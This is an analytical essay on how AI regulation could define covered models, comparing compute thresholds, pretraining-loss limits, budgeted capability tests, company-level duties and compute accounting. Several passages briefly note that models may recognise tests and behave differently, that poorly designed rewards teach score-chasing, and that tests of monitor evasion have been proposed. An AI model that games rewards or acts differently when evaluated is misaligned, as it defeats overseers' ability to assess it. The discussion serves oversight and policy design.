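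Raising the threshold has the opposite problem of exempting capable models, and recent evidence makes that problem look worse. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, in many cases far less. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), these included models that had advanced the frontier. A threshold of 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 13 times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute, would have exempted all of them.

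backslashN (2026) wrote in a LessWrong forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that the disclosure was bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since the figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov supposed that Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods introduced since then are three times as efficient, so an equally capable model would still need 10^26 FLOP. Both assumptions are guesses. Another threefold gain would lower the requirement to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

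A law could use two compute thresholds, one that rises over time and one that falls. The rising threshold would trigger costly duties for frontier developers, while the falling one would require only a notification and a few tests for specific dangers. Article 51 of the EU AI Act already lets the Commission amend its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, but California's legislature would have to pass a new law to change its own.

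### When the trend breaks

A threshold that falls automatically by a fixed percentage each year saves officials from arguing about every update, but it works well only if progress continues at its past rate. OpenAI's data on pretraining loss suggest that the rate can change suddenly.

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training:

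- loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40 per cent, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 per cent.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, measured on its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. A further improvement of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate but less than eight months at the new one. A regulator who had planned around the 2022–2025 trend would have expected the capabilities of late 2026 to arrive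 years later.

The change in loss does not directly measure a change in training efficiency, because developers can also reduce loss by using more compute. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to AI automating the work. But if training efficiency improved eightfold in one year instead of 2.8-fold, a threshold lowered on schedule would end the year 2.9 times too high. Even if progress then returned to its old rate, the threshold would stay that far off until someone corrected it.

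The break may be partly an artefact of measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that Toby Ord worries the way OpenAI measured loss produced the shape of the curve, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect earlier comparisons. Even so, thezvi doubts that these problems explain the acceleration.

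A second trend also broke. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well several possible curves predicted later data on each of four measures of capability. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. This break came from post-training, whereas the one described above came from pre-training, so an index based on only one of these stages would have missed one of the breaks.

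Indexing the threshold to measurements would be safer than indexing it to a forecast. Each year, an agency could find the least training compute any developer had used to reach a fixed test score, and set the threshold slightly below that amount. Developers would have to disclose their training compute to the agency, even for models below the current threshold. The threshold would also fall only after someone had built a more efficient model.

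### A limit on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants to use loss as a limit. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss, or beyond a limit on other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would define "well enough" in advance, for instance as having developed a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

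If a developer trains an equally good base model (a model before reinforcement learning) with a tenth of the compute, the model falls below a compute threshold, but a loss limit still covers it because its loss stays the same. For this reason, a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, considered loss a better guide than compute, though perhaps not exactly the right measure.

Loss takes no account of reinforcement learning or of extra inference. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss data in December, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities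 Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, scores rose from 130 to 140 between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while loss barely changed.

Kaplan also worries that developers might respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what its users want. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also replied that companies could use a pause in pre-training to find better ways to train. In Anthropic's automated tests, larger models showed slightly less misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to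 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A limit that kept base models small could therefore make alignment worse. Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is weak because newer models are better at recognising when they are being tested.

Pachocki had already listed most of these weaknesses, including that loss ignores reasoning, and proposed using it alongside other measurements. He also noted that different companies use different test data. Microsoft partly answered that objection by testing its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer. It scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. For companies with different tokenizers, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested converting the loss to bits per byte of text:

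- bits per byte = loss per token × number of tokens ÷ (number of bytes × log 2)

Without this conversion, a developer could make its model look worse just by using longer tokens. If each token covered 25 per cent more text, an equally good model would have a loss of 1.0 instead of 0.8. Even with the conversion, a developer could still choose training data that make a model slightly worse on the agreed test set but leave it just as capable elsewhere.

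### A lower threshold for reasoning models

Ord suggests adding a second compute threshold to deal with inference scaling. The main threshold would remain at 10^26 FLOP of pre-training. A lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, would apply to models post-trained to use a lot of inference.

This proposal would probably cover OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It would also cover DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model built on V3, but not V3 itself, which owed its strength to efficient training. The proposal therefore addresses extra inference but not more efficient training.

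Ord acknowledges that a second threshold would make the rules more complex and blur the clear line that makes the current ones effective. Lawmakers would have to define what counts as post-training for heavy inference. Most leading models now reason at length, so any reasonable definition would include them. The rule would then work much like a general threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which dozens of models had passed by mid-2025. Even LG's EXAONE 4.0, which fits on a gaming graphics card, would reach that threshold with 5.2 trillion training tokens, less than a quarter of the number now used to train some smaller models.

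Developers could also avoid the lower threshold by publishing a model without reasoning training and leaving others to add it. The Shanghai researchers who trained a Qwen model on answers from o1 needed only about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, by the earlier estimate. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning a covered model, which Pistillo and colleagues give as 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. That is over a million times the compute the Shanghai team used. A threshold low enough to cover such work would also include a huge number of hobbyists and students.

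### Testing capabilities at a stated budget

A more direct approach is to test whether a model can do something dangerous. Ord suggests that regulators rely more on such tests and assume that users will spend a lot on inference. He points out that the EU's AI Act would allow this but California's SB 53 would not, because it defines frontier models by compute alone.

Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the Commission should consider when deciding whether to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of business and individual users. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, requires signatories to account for inference compute when they assess risk. Their results would be easier to compare if each developer stated the inference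 compute budget it used.

The budget should reflect what an attacker will be able to afford while the model remains in use:

- test budget = attacker's future budget × (annual fall in price)^years

Testers who want to find out what someone could do with $1,000 per task in two years would need to spend $9,000 per task now if prices fall threefold a year, or $169,000 if they fall 13-fold a year. Testing 100 tasks would cost between $900,000 and about $17 million. Neither rate accounts for new techniques that make better use of the same tokens.

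For a closed model, a regulator could reduce the cost of testing by using today's inference prices and repeating the tests each year, because the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw the model if the results get worse. For an open-weight model, repeat tests would mainly warn defenders, so the developer would have to run the more expensive tests before release.

METR has developed a measure that includes cost, although it was not designed for regulation. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement for the same money. The agent is better value than the human only below that budget. METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each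 1 per cent improvement in speed. It gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 per run, and their horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

A law could use a measure like this to impose duties once an agent outperformed people on a dangerous task at a certain budget. The horizon would rise as inference got cheaper, even if the model did not change. But METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain. Results also need careful checking, because apparent gains by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 in the speedrun turned out to be noise.

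The main weakness of capability tests is that they can't be run until a model exists, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training. Tests can also miss capabilities if the developer doesn't try hard to elicit them, or if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Independent testers with their own budgets would reduce the problem of weak effort, but not that of models recognising tests, which OpenAI expects them to get even better at. IT之家 reports that Kaplan wants to combine capability benchmarks with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors based inside companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

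### Regulating the company

Lawmakers could also impose duties on a company as a whole, regardless of which models it makes. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) and suggested spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. A covered company would have to show that its security, testing and internal use of AI were adequate.

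Covering all of a large developer's models avoids several of the accounting problems with training compute. Regulators would not need to decide whether a small model was new or a distilled version of a larger one, or work out how much inference the company had used to write training data. The Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP would be covered because Anthropic is a large developer. Models that a company never released would also be covered, which is why Ord thinks secrecy about internal models may strengthen the case for this approach.

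California already reserves its strictest duties for developers that have both a frontier model and more than $500 million in revenue. Revenue is a poor measure of risk because a well-funded start-up can train a powerful model before it sells anything. Spending on research and compute would be a better measure, but lawmakers would have to count the spending of the whole corporate group. Otherwise, a company could stay under the threshold by dividing its work between subsidiaries.

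Efficiency gains are unlikely to exempt the leading companies, which tend to use their savings to run larger experiments. But the gains help smaller companies catch up without spending enough to reach the trigger. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, for example, came within months of closed models. A trigger low enough to include Zhipu would have to be less than a tenth of Anthropic's spending on compute, and would also cover other companies that pose little danger. Regulating companies therefore works better for the secret models of a few large developers than for capabilities that have started to spread.

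### Counting all of a company's compute

Total inference compute mostly measures a model's popularity, so adding it to training compute would be a poor way to account for inference scaling, even though it seems the simplest. A harmless chatbot with a billion users would soon pass the threshold, while an attacker who used 10,000 times the normal amount of compute on one task would barely affect the total. The total would also not reflect savings that leave the number of operations unchanged, such as those from quantisation.

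A more useful approach would be to record what a company does with all its chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes this as a way to verify a slowdown in AI development. A company would log the chip-hours, chip type and user for every job. For inference, it would also record the model, the number of tokens and whether the output was used in training. It would then convert the chip-hours to a common unit, separate those spent making AI more capable from the rest, and publish the results, for instance every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the results.

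In one example, a company uses 66 per cent of its compute to develop more capable models, including 2 per cent spent on answers to customers that later help with training. Under an agreement to slow down, the share for development would fall to 20 per cent and the share for serving customers would rise to 51 per cent. The method counts inference used for reinforcement learning and synthetic data as development, which power meters cannot do.

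This method depends on honest records. A company could mislabel its research or use undeclared chips. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. For a large company, that would still be a lot of compute. A company that had the equivalent of a million H100s and hid 6 per cent of them could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 40 days.

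Dean and Larsen want companies to first include the figures in the safety plans that California requires, and later report them where stronger penalties apply, such as in financial statements. Some companies may accept at least part of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute and describes plans to let outside evaluators check them.

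Limits on chip-hours also weaken as algorithms improve. Cutting the share for development from 66 to 20 per cent is a 3.3-fold reduction. If the company's total compute stayed the same and development work became three times more efficient each year, the smaller share would support as much development as the original one after about 13 months. Efficiency might improve more slowly during a slowdown, since companies would run fewer experiments, but the limit would still need regular updates. A threshold for total chip holdings has the same problem, and lowering it makes it harder to enforce because it then covers smaller clusters.

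### How the proposals compare

The table applies the four tests to each proposal. It assumes that an outside authority can inspect the relevant records.

| Proposal | Measurable in advance | Hard to game | Few firms burdened without cause | Robust to efficiency gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the compute threshold | Yes | Moderately | Yes | No, more dangerous models fall below it |
| Lower the compute threshold | Yes | Moderately | Less so each year | Yes, if the estimated rate is right |
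| Lower threshold for reasoning models | Mostly | No, others can add the reasoning | No | For extra inference, but not better training |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Roughly, by forecast | Only with shared test data | Yes | For pre-training only |
| Capability tests at a stated budget | No | Only with independent testers | Yes, with a first filter | Yes, if repeated or run at a future budget |
| Duties on large companies | Yes | Moderately | Yes | For the largest developers only |
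| Accounts of all compute | Yes, from planned use | Only with strong audits | Yes, if limited to large companies | No, unless limits fall |

A compute threshold can be applied before a model is trained, but it goes out of date as algorithms improve. Capability tests don't have that problem, but they come after training. Supporters of thresholds recommend using compute to decide which models need testing, which would combine the strengths of both. Regulators would have to lower the threshold over time, because an outdated one would leave dangerous models untested.

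The cost of testing limits how far regulators can lower the compute threshold. A $900,000 set of tests adds less than 1 per cent to the cost of a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but 17 per cent at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A regulator could start with a cheap round of tests and spend the full amount only on models that made some progress. A first round of 100 tasks at $100 each would cost $10,000. This round might miss a model that succeeds only after very long reasoning, so the regulator would also need to give a few randomly chosen models the full tests.

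Duties on large companies would also cover models that those companies keep secret or train with little compute. A falling compute threshold would still be necessary to cover smaller developers that publish capable models. Neither measure would restrain someone who downloads such a model and runs it years later on cheaper chips. The most important test for open-weight models is therefore the one done before release, using the larger compute budget that users are expected to have later.
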